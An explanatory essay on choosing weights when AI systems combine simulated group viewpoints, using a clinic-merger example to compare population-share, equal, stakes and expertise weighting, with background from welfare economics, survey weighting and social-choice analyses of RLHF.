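# Choosing Weights When AI Combines Simulated Viewpoints

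## How a model blends viewpoints and where weights enter

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue passages and answer questions. It can estimate how a particular group of people, such as farmers or people over seventy, would answer a question. Software can get these estimates for several groups and combine them into one output, such as a summary of a debate, a poll forecast or a recommendation. The field that studies such systems is called pluralistic alignment. Its premise is that disagreement between people carries information that is lost when a system is tuned to one average preference.

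Combining the estimates requires a weight for each group, a number that sets how much the group's view counts. The weights sum to one. The problem of choosing weights is older than computers. Pollsters weight their respondents, federal constitutions give small provinces extra seats, and public bodies that fund medical treatments have to decide whose preferences define a good outcome. With language models, a line of code or the make-up of a training set can determine the weights without anyone having discussed them.

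### The clinic merger

Suppose a town asks whether its clinic should merge with a hospital 40 km away. Residents who rarely use the clinic make up 90% of the town, and 60% of them favour the merger. Regular patients make up 8%, and only 20% of them favour it. The remaining 2% are health professionals who work elsewhere, and 80% of them favour it. This division into groups, called a partition, comes before any weighting, and here it puts every resident in exactly one group.

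The example simply supplies the three levels of support. A system with no survey of the town would have to estimate them.

### How a model estimates a group's view

The method that takes the least effort is the persona prompt, a short description of a person or group placed before the question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats: a question-and-answer pair that states the attribute, a first-person line such as "I currently reside in the South", and an instruction to answer as if one lived there. Governments already use the technique. *Before It Goes Public* (GovTech Singapore, 2026) describes Echo, a tool whose AI personas help public officers find blind spots in a message before citizens see it.

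Researchers disagree about how well persona prompts work. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews a literature with conflicting results and few stable findings. One stable finding is that the choice of attributes matters and adding more does not reliably help. The paper also reports that a model with no persona tends to give the majority's answer.

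In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel for each task, using data the panel had collected about each person before 2023. They then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. On the panel's recurring questions, the gap between GPT-5.4's answer distributions and the real ones fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.306 with the most detailed personas, on a measure where zero means identical. Exact matches with individuals' answers rose much less, from 47.8% to 53.1%. The personas did best on common patterns of response and worst on rare ones, although accuracy differed little by gender, age or household type. This is a mild concern for the clinic, because its regular patients are a small group whose answer conflicts with the town's.

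Another approach models individuals instead of groups. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a system on labels from annotators, who are paid to label text, to predict how each of them would judge a new online comment. The method needs past judgements from each person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, show how important those judgements are. They trained a model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, covering matters such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model an annotator's identity number improved its predictions far more than giving it the annotator's age, gender, race and education. For annotators absent from the training data, neither kind of information helped. Being a regular patient probably reveals more about someone's view of a clinic merger than an age bracket reveals about their sense of politeness, but this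 is a guess, and testing it would require asking patients.

Models can also be trained on survey data to predict how a group answers. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on 3,362 American survey questions and about 70,000 pairings of a subgroup with its answers. The models learn to predict the full spread of a subgroup's answers instead of only the most popular one. This reduced the distance from the human answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best competing methods. For Llama 3 70B on one standard set of questions, the distance fell from 0.138 with the best persona prompt to 0.094 with fine-tuning. Two samples of real respondents differ by about 0.031, so a good part of the error remains.

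In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues trained six small community models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, and let a larger model draw on their comments. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the method assumes each community model represents its population well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test. The objection also applies to many other methods, because a weight multiplies whatever estimate it is applied to, even a wrong one.

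### The mixture formula

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, give the usual way to combine such estimates:

P(y | x) = Σₖ aₖ Pₖ(y | x), with every aₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ aₖ = 1

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and k numbers the simulated perspectives from 1 to K. Pₖ(y | x) is the probability that perspective k gives answer y, and aₖ is that perspective's weight. The result, P(y | x), is a mixture, which is a weighted average of the perspectives' answer distributions. The weights may change with the question, so patients could get more weight on a question about a clinic than on one about a car park.

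For the merger, x is the town's question, y is "in favour", and the three values of Pₖ are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.80, so only the weights are left to choose.

| Basis of the weights | Rarely use the clinic | Regular patients | Health professionals | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 57% |
| Equal per group | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 53% |
| Stakes, 1:20:1 per person | 0.357 | 0.635 | 0.008 | 35% |
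| Expertise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 72% |

The stakes row takes one more step to calculate than the others. Stakes are how much a decision affects a person's interests. The row is based on the assumption that the merger matters twenty times as much to a regular patient as to anyone else. Multiplying each group's population share by its stakes gives 0.90, 1.60 and 0.02, which sum to 2.52. Dividing each product by that sum gives the weights.

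The 1:20:1 ratio, the expertise weights, the population shares and the levels of support are all made up for this example. In a real town, a census and a survey could check the population shares and levels of support, but no survey could establish by itself that professionals deserve 80% of the weight. Residents' opinions are the same in every row, so average support ranges from 35% to 72% only because the weights differ.

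Weights also determine how much an error in one group's estimate changes the total. If the simulation put the patients' support at 30% instead of 20%, the population-share total would rise by less than one percentage point and the stakes total by more than six. A model that matches the overall figure at one set of weights may not match it at another. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case of two equally weighted groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose an option, and a model that swaps the two figures. The average is 50% either way, so it doesn't reveal the error. If the weights change to 0.9 and 0.1, the true average becomes 74% and the model's becomes 26%. Someone who wants to reweight simulated groups therefore needs evidence that each group's estimate is right.

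### Showing the range, matching the frequencies, choosing an action

What a weight means depends on the purpose of the output. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism, which most later work adopts. A system has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole spectrum of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A system has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully follow one specified perspective, as persona prompts require. In the mixture, this amounts to giving one group a weight of one. Wu and Bodhwani add that deciding how to act on people's beliefs is a different task from learning what those beliefs are, and needs separate treatment.

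When the aim is to show the range of views, giving a view weight means including it in the answer. Feng and colleagues' system has a mode for this in which every community model comments and the large model writes a summary, with no numerical weights. Scoring the result does involve numerical weights. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate how far a compromise statement represents their perspective, and the coverage score counts each faction equally, whatever its size. By that standard, a summary of the clinic debate that left out the patients would miss one of the three views, even though patients are only 8% of the town. Including every view risks false balance, where a fringe position appears to have half the public behind it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support for each answer alongside its content. The summary would then include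 the patients' view and tell readers what share of the town holds it.

Matching frequencies is a factual aim, so the weights can be right or wrong. If the groups do not overlap, together cover everyone, and have sound estimates, the correct weight for each group is its share of the population. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest using the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents for the United States. Weights can also serve this aim without representing population shares. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulate a pool of agents and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce known survey results, so a large weight means that an agent is useful for prediction.

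The best-fitting weights can differ from population shares even when the groups are demographic. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated groups defined by attributes such as age, gender and religion, and compared the results with surveys from 131 countries. Equal weights matched the surveys slightly better than population weights on all four models tested, reducing the error by 0.5% to 3%. The researchers attribute this to larger errors on the groups with larger weights, and they caution that equal weighting is not a universal rule. Their method of calculating population weights may also contribute. They multiplied separate statistics, such as the share of women and the share of a religion, as if the attributes were independent, so the weights only approximate each group's true size. Under either explanation, the finding reflects errors in a particular simulation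 and is not a reason to think that a small group deserves as much say as a large one.

When the output is a decision, choosing weights means judging whose view should govern. Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for such decisions, such as whether a website should keep or remove a comment. The person in charge of the system specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's verdict and combines the predictions. Each group's share of the seats acts as its weight, and the person who allots the seats has to do so openly.

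Of the four clinic totals, 57% is correct as a forecast of a referendum in which everyone votes, and 35% is an error. As a basis for deciding, however, 35% may be more defensible, if one accepts that people who would have to travel should count for more. A decision also requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many perspectives into one result. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, complain that a single weighted score cannot show which values overrode which others. Here, the total of 57% in favour does not show that four out of five regular patients are opposed.

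### Where weights enter

The aₖ in the formula are the visible weights. They are set last, after two other choices have given some people more influence than others.

Weights can enter through the developers' choice of whose data to collect. Suh and colleagues cite evidence that language models, without further training, mirror the opinions of wealthy and educated Americans and stereotype groups that the training data underrepresent. Gordon and colleagues point out that developers in ordinary machine learning pay several annotators to label each example and keep the majority's label, which discards the minority's views before training begins. In their experiment, eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the juries implied by a large existing dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was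 31.5 times as high. The change in membership altered 14% of the classifications. Whether the new classifications were better depends on who should judge such comments, but using the old dataset already meant accepting one answer to that question. In the town, a questionnaire left in the clinic's waiting room and one posted on a commuters' website would distort the results in opposite directions.

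Weights next enter through the choice of which perspectives to simulate. Wu and colleagues let a language model pick the attributes that seem relevant to each question, beyond age and gender, and then discard combinations it finds implausible. They acknowledge that this filter can remove real minorities. A group that is removed has a weight of zero, and Wu and Bodhwani stress that no later weighting can bring it back. Merging groups has a subtler effect. If the system divided the town by age and gender alone, and estimated every group correctly, the population-share total would still be 57%, but regular patients would no longer be a separate group, so nobody could give them extra weight for their stakes. Splitting a group can also distort the result, because under equal weights its two halves together count twice as much as any other group.

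The number of personas can also affect the weights. A programmer who writes ten personas for each of the town's groups and averages all thirty answers has given the groups equal weight, perhaps without noticing, and will report 53%. Wu and colleagues guard against this by averaging within each group first, so that extra personas add detail without increasing the group's weight.

The last point where weights can enter is the combination of the groups' answers. Changing the weights here takes almost no extra computation if the system has kept those answers separate. Wu and colleagues note that their weights can be changed afterwards without using the model again, so the town could publish all four totals from a single set of simulations. Other designs have no weights to adjust at this stage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, for example, Fu, Son and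 Bogunovic (2026) train one small model to produce a range of views directly, with no separate models to combine. Any weighting is then an implicit weight inside the trained model, meaning an influence on the output that nobody stated and perhaps nobody chose.

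## What a weight does: scales, averages and votes

The clinic table averages the percentages of people in favour. Many systems instead combine scores, such as ratings of how good each option would be for each group, and rank the options by a weighted sum. The best-known argument for ranking options this way comes from welfare economics, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

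Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the weighted sum from assumptions about risky choices. A utility, in this setting, is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives three assumptions, in a slightly stronger form than Harsanyi's own:

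1. Each person's ranking of risky prospects obeys expected utility theory. This means that one prospect is better for the person than another if the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, is higher.
2. The overall ranking, of what is better for everyone taken together, also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the Pareto condition.

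It follows that a weighted sum represents the overall ranking:

V(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ(x), with every aᵢ > 0

Here x is an outcome, uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i, and aᵢ is that person's weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show why with a two-person example. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. If an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.6. Let Bob's utility for a strawberry be 0.5. The overall scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. On that scale, w is the value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v is the value of the reverse.

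We can find the overall value X of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry by comparing two coin tosses. In toss A, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In toss B, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. Toss A is worth 0.5X. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6w, and a strawberry for Bob with a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5v, so toss B is worth 0.5(0.6w + 0.5v). Therefore X = 0.6w + 0.5v. The same formula applied to two bananas gives w + v = 1.

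The assumptions do not determine w. If there is only one banana, someone who thinks Ann should have it will set w above one half, someone who favours Bob will set it below, and both can satisfy all three assumptions. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument establishes "at most weighted utilitarianism". *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) adds assumptions that tie the theorem more closely to the classical utilitarian sum of well-being, but it does not show that the weights are equal either.

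Another dispute is about what the sum measures. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles need not measure welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, total utility is about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory provided one, so the dispute is largely about what the word means. Even if Greaves is right, a rating from 0 to 10 that a model writes for a persona does not come from anyone's choices between gambles, so the theorem alone doesn't justify adding such ratings.

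### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's framework assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem that arises when they don't. Two men agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel 0 and losing −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for each man, so both prefer it, and the Pareto condition then makes it better overall. Yet one man will win and the other will die, so their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 if they don't fight.

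Mongin (2016) calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that the Pareto principle is far too broad if it covers such cases. In the clinic example, patients might back the merger because they expect the building to stay open, while taxpayers back it because they expect it to close. A simulation that recorded only support would show a consensus.

Gilboa and colleagues respond by applying the Pareto condition only to prospects whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and society's probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. The two sets of weights need not match. A town could therefore give patients more weight on how bad a long journey is, and health professionals more weight on whether the merger would shorten waiting times. A single support figure per group combines the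 two judgements, so they can't be weighted separately.

The unrestricted condition has a different consequence for a machine that serves two people with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that fixed weights are enough if the two share their beliefs, but that otherwise the weights have to change over time. An earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), states more plainly that each person's weight changes in proportion to how well that person predicted what the machine observes. If both weights start at 0.5, and one person had given an observed event a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. Both people can accept this rule in advance because each expects to be the better predictor. Their agreement has the same structure as the duel, so anyone who rejects spurious unanimity has reason to doubt the shifting weights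 too.

### Why equal weights need a common scale

Expected utility theory doesn't fix the zero or the unit of each person's scale, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Moving one group's zero adds the same amount to every option's score, so it cannot change the ranking, but changing the group's unit can. Suppose regular patients and other residents score two options, and the system gives the two groups equal weights.

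| Option | Patients' score | Others' score | Average, equal weights | Average, patients' scores doubled | Average, patients' weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Keep the clinic | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 |

Merging wins at first, but doubling either the patients' scores or their weight relative to the others' reverses the result. The last two columns differ only by a factor of 1.5, which comes from rescaling the weights to sum to one. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the scores are comparable. A model could accidentally tilt the result by writing cautious scores between 4 and 6 for one persona and using the full range for another. Forecasts of how people will answer avoid this problem, because a probability of 60% is on the same scale for every group.

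Economists have long argued over whether a true common scale exists. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people, which many modern economists reject, using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if every such increase counts equally, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl hold that the scale of people's utilities generally cannot be found without money payments, so someone has to choose one.

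### Normalising by range or by variance

A common choice is to rescale each group's scores to a standard size. Normalising by range gives each group's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Normalising by variance subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so every group's scores have the same spread. With only two options, every group that has a preference ends up with the same gap between its two scores under either method. With more options, the two methods can give different results, as in this invented example with equal weights.

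| Option | Patients' score | Others' score | Average after range | Average after variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 1 | 10 | **0.55** | 0.29 |
| Keep the clinic | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | **0.36** |
| Weekly bus to the hospital | 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Telephone advice only | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.83 |

The patients have one favourite and dislike everything else about equally. Their scores have a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with 5 for the other residents, who split the options into two good and two bad. Dividing by the smaller number gives the patients' favourite a bigger lead, and the clinic stays open.

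Range is easier to explain, but it depends only on a group's highest and lowest scores. If the list gained a proposal that patients scored at −10, their range would double and the gap between their favourite and the merger would shrink from 0.9 to 0.45, even if nobody intended to adopt the proposal. Variance uses every score, so it is less sensitive to a single extreme option in a long list, but adding several near-copies of an option changes it. Under either method, whoever draws up the list of options influences the weights. Both methods also magnify weak preferences. After rescaling, a group that scores all the options between 5.0 and 5.1 has as large a range or variance as a group facing the loss of its only clinic.

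Neither method measures how much the options matter to people. In the fruit example, the scales already run from 0 to 1, but the weights still have to be chosen. Normalising by range and then weighting equally sets w to one half, which is a judgement that moving Ann from her worst option to her best is worth the same as doing so for Bob.

Immorlica and colleagues choose the scales by a different standard, equal power. They measure a person's power by the loss that the person's influence imposes on everyone else, and they set the scales so that a little more power would be worth the same to each person. When a large population decides one issue, and each person's loss grows as the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, the outcome is the median of the ideals. Giving everyone the same scaling factor would produce the mean. If three residents want the clinic open for 20,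 30 and 70 hours a week, the mean is 40 and the median is 30. If the third resident asks for 100 hours instead, the mean rises to 50 and the median stays at 30.

### Averages and votes

In an average on a common scale, a group's weight is also its influence. If a group with a weight of 0.49 goes from wholly opposed to wholly in favour, the average rises by 49 percentage points. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) describes a weighted average of probabilities as a random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to adopting the view of one member picked at random, with the weights as the chances. The paper contrasts this with logarithmic pooling, which raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one. If two equally weighted groups put the chance of an answer at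 50% and 1%, the same weights give 25.5% under the weighted average and about 9% under logarithmic pooling.

In voting, influence can differ even more from weight. Suppose three voters have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. A voter is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter.

| Winning coalition | Total weight | Decisive voters |
|---|---|---|
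| 50 and 49 | 99 | 50 and 49 |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | 50 and 1 |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | 50 |

Suppose three voters have weights of 50, 49 and 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A voter is decisive in a winning combination if the proposal would fail without them. The voter with 50 is decisive three times and the other two once each, so those two have equal voting power even though one has 49 times the weight of the other. Raising the quota to 52 changes the counts to 2, 2 and 0, because 50 and 1 are no longer enough. This method treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is not true of real groups with correlated opinions. The square-root rule for allotting votes to countries of different sizes rests on similar reasoning.

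A system that averages views but reports only the winning side turns the average into a vote. With population weights, the town's support for the merger is 55.6% if all regular patients oppose it and 63.6% if they all favour it. Patients are 8% of the town, so their views move the percentage but cannot change the headline "residents support the merger". Voting avoids the problem of scales, because a yes or no has no unit that anyone can double. But it counts a mild preference as much as a desperate one, unless the votes are weighted by stakes.

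### Anonymity

Social choice theory, the study of rules for collective decisions, has an axiom called anonymity, which requires a rule to treat people alike. A rule satisfies it if the result stays the same whenever people exchange opinions. Giving Ann a weight of two thirds and Bob a weight of one third violates anonymity, because support is 67% if Ann is in favour and Bob is opposed, but 33% if they swap opinions.

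Unequal group weights can still treat residents equally. Population-share weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 satisfy anonymity among residents because every resident counts the same. Equal group weights satisfy anonymity among the groups but violate it among residents, because one health professional then counts as much as 45 people who rarely use the clinic. A claim that a rule treats everyone equally is therefore incomplete without the units it applies to.

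Stakes weights fail the axiom in this form, since the total would change if a patient and a commuter swapped opinions. They can satisfy a broader version, in which people swap circumstances as well as opinions, if anyone with the same stakes would get the same weight. Fleurbaey and Mongin note a similar distinction in work on normalised utilities, where the weights do not depend only on people's names.

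Anonymity can also fix the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utilities then lie on one scale and count equally. The principle makes sense only if levels of well-being are comparable between people, so anyone who rejects such comparisons cannot use it to set the weights.

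### Fitting weights to a guarantee

Weights can also be applied at the end of the reasoning. In *Who Should We Listen to More*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a system in which an AI model predicts people's preferences and some predictions are replaced with real answers, bought on a limited budget. To decide whom to ask, their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, estimates how accurately the resulting data would represent each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the questions that most increase a weighted total of these scores.

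They prove that equal weights can break a guarantee that the budget could have met. Their proof uses a two-person case, illustrated here with numbers. The data represent Ann at 0.4 and Bob at 0.2, the budget covers one question, and asking either person raises that person's score to 1. The guarantee is 1 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob. Asking Ann meets it and gives a mean score of 0.6. Asking Bob leaves Ann at 0.4, which breaks the guarantee, but gives a mean of 0.7, so equal weights favor asking Bob. A question raises Ann's score by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.8, so any weight above 4/7 for Ann reverses the choice. If the guarantee were instead 1 for Bob and 0.4 for Ann, any weight below 4/7 for Ann would meet it.

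The general theorem shows that suitable weights exist whenever some allocation within the budget could meet all the guarantees at once. It requires that the groups divide the population without overlap, that each guarantee set a minimum for a group's average score, and that the objective be a plain weighted sum. Everyone in a group gets the same positive weight. At least one of the best allocations under those weights meets every guarantee, but if several tie for best, the one chosen may not. Ding and colleagues add that the weights may depend on the case and on the guarantees.

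The plain sum is an important condition, because the method also has a setting that gives more priority to people whom the data represent badly. Ding and colleagues prove that if this priority is strong enough, and only one allocation is best for the worst-off person, the method chooses that allocation whatever the weights are, as long as they are all positive. In the two-person case, it would then ask Bob even if Ann had six sevenths of the weight.

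The theorem also does not extend to every kind of decision. Suppose keeping the clinic is worth 1 to patients and 0 to everyone else, merging it is worth 0 to patients and 1 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.4 to both groups. The compromise would guarantee each group 0.4, but no set of weights gives it the highest weighted average, because its average is always 0.4 and one of the other options always reaches at least 0.5. Ding and colleagues' result holds because each answer improves one person's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other answers.

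In their experiments, weights strongly affected data collection but had little effect on the accuracy of the trained models, so a group's stated weight is poor evidence of its influence on the finished model. They doubled the weight of a random tenth of their synthetic personas relative to the rest. That tenth then received more than a third of the questions, and the accuracy of its data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. But when they trained models on data collected under four different priority settings, accuracy for the personas in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points on any measure, in the two datasets where they made this comparison.

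The theorem also shows how easily weights can justify a result that someone already wants. In the clinic example, a council that hopes to block the merger can leave every opinion unchanged and argue about stakes. Average support falls below 50% once the merger matters more than four times as much to a regular patient as to anyone else, and a ratio of five is no harder to defend than three. Fixing the ratio before anyone computes the totals, and keeping it for later decisions, removes much of this freedom. A council could also decide openly that patients deserve a guarantee and derive the weights from it. It would then have to defend the guarantee on its own merits, because weights derived from the guarantee cannot also justify it.

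## Weighting by population share

A council that weights by population share gives each group a weight equal to its share of the people. Every resident counts once, and anyone can check the weights against a census. Much of the rule's appeal is that it leaves fewer choices to argue about. Splitting a group into smaller ones doesn't give its members more say, as it would under equal weights per group. There is also no stakes ratio to set, so residents who dislike a result can't complain that someone tuned the ratio to produce it.

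### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

People who answer a survey rarely match the public, and pollsters have long used population shares to correct for this. Junker (2012), in *Post-Stratification Challenges*, a set of course notes, gives the standard formula:

weight = population proportion / sample proportion

This weight applies to each respondent. Multiplying it by a group's share of the sample gives the group's weight in the mixture formula. Suppose the town leaves a questionnaire in the clinic's waiting room, and half the people who fill it in are regular patients.

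| Group | Share of sample | Share of town | Weight per respondent | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely use the clinic | 45% | 90% | 2.00 | 60% |
| Regular patients | 50% | 8% | 0.16 | 20% |
| Health professionals | 5% | 2% | 0.40 | 80% |

The raw average is 41% in favour, and the weighted average is 57%, the true figure for the town.

Junker adds the condition that, within each group, whether people respond must not depend on what they would have answered. The waiting-room sample probably fails this condition, because residents who rarely use the clinic but happen to be sitting in it may be fonder of it than their neighbours. If only 40% of these residents favour the merger, the raw average is 32% and the weighted average is 39%, so weighting recovers 7 points of the 25-point shortfall.

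Real surveys have shown a similar shortfall. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared many adjustments on online surveys whose respondents had volunteered. Across 24 benchmarks, the average bias was 8.4 percentage points without weighting, and no adjustment brought it below 6. Larger samples did not reduce the bias. With one type of adjustment, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

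Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million Korean personas released by the chip maker NVIDIA. They sorted the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. Every cell contained personas, and weights between 0.87 and 1.24 were enough to match the official population exactly. These weights correct only the mix of sex, age and province. If the personas of women over seventy in Seoul answer differently from real women over seventy in Seoul, the weighted total will still include that error.

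Song and Hong also measured the error from a common shortcut, multiplying the separate shares of each sex, age group and province as if they were independent. This misstates the share of some combination of cells by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the unweighted personas. Wu and colleagues took the same kind of shortcut in their simulation of 131 countries.

Population weights can also correct the mix of people who train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. The raters are often whoever was easy to recruit. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) picked a panel of 145 raters by sortition, the quota-controlled lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. The panel roughly matched American adults on seven attributes,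 including age, religion and education. They trained one set of models on the panel's judgements alone and another on every rater's judgements, each weighted by the chance that the lottery would pick that rater.

They then tested the models against 75 principles drawn from a representative American panel. The models trained on the selected panel ranked first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted models beat the unweighted ones. Averaged over many lotteries, the training objective for a selected panel is the same as the weighted objective, so the selected panel's lead over the weighted version may be partly due to the particular panel the lottery produced.

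### Which population counts

Someone has to define the population before a census can supply the shares. Song and Hong compared their personas with several official counts. The largest error in any subgroup's share was 0.56 percentage points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals living in the country. It rose to 1.42 points when the same census included foreign residents, who make up about 4% of the adults it counts. Against the April 2026 population register, which excludes foreign residents but includes nationals living abroad, the largest error was 1.81 points. The date matters too, because the register's population shares had shifted by 1.6 points in 15 months.

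Courts also face the question of which population to count. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, note that in *Evenwel v. Abbott* the US Supreme Court discussed total population, eligible voters and registered voters as possible bases for dividing up seats. Naming a target population still leaves a choice about whom to recruit. Sana and colleagues aimed to represent American adults but drew their panel from raters in several countries, so some of the people who filled the American quotas for age and religion did not live in America.

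For the clinic, the choice of population can decide the outcome. Support for the merger is 20% among regular patients but 57% among all residents. If nearby villages with half the town's population also depend on the clinic, and 20% of villagers favour the merger, support among everyone affected is 45%.

Population weights depend on whether designers count users, citizens or everyone the decision affects. Users know the service and are easy to find, but counting only them leaves out people who gave up on the service or never had access to it. Citizens already have an accepted way of making decisions together, though it usually excludes children and foreign residents. Counting everyone affected best fits the reason for consulting people, but no census lists those people, so the weights lose their main advantage, which is that outsiders can check them. Health agencies make a comparable choice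 when they survey a representative sample of the public instead of patients. Population weighting leaves designers less discretion than a stakes ratio does, but the remaining discretion can be large, and most of it lies in choosing the population. This difficulty doesn't arise when forecasting a vote, because the right population is whoever will vote.

### Population-proportional alignment

A model can be unrepresentative even if its raters perfectly represent the population. Suppose 45% of residents rank merging first, then a weekly bus to the hospital, then keeping the clinic as it is. Another 35% rank keeping the clinic first, then the bus, then merging. The last 20% rank the bus first, then keeping the clinic, then merging.

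*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people disagree like this, standard RLHF gives each answer one score, and that under ideal conditions these scores rank the answers by the Borda rule, an old voting method. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Here the bus scores 60% and the other two options 45% each. A model trained to maximise the score would always recommend the bus, which one resident in five ranks first.

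Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a different target, which they call population-proportional alignment. Their axiom requires, for every answer y,

π(y) / w(y) ≥ α

where w(y) is the share of people who rank y first, π(y) is the probability that the model gives y, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, each answer appears exactly as often as people rank it first. An α of 0.5 means that every answer appears at least half that often. Always recommending the bus breaks the axiom for any α, because the other two options never appear.

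Comparisons between pairs of answers do not show how many people rank each answer first, but they do set an upper limit on that share. If an answer gets only 35% support in its worst head-to-head comparison, at most 35% of people can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues set each answer's probability in proportion to this limit.

| Option | First choice of | Worst head-to-head result | Probability under the method |
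|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 45% | 45% | 33% |
| Keep the clinic | 35% | 35% | 26% |
| Weekly bus | 20% | 55% | 41% |

The ceilings add up to 1.35, so merging and keeping the clinic each get 1/1.35, or 74%, of their proportional share. The bus gets about twice its share because a popular second choice and a popular first choice look the same in the comparisons. The method is exactly proportional with two options, but Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can always be exactly proportional with more than two.

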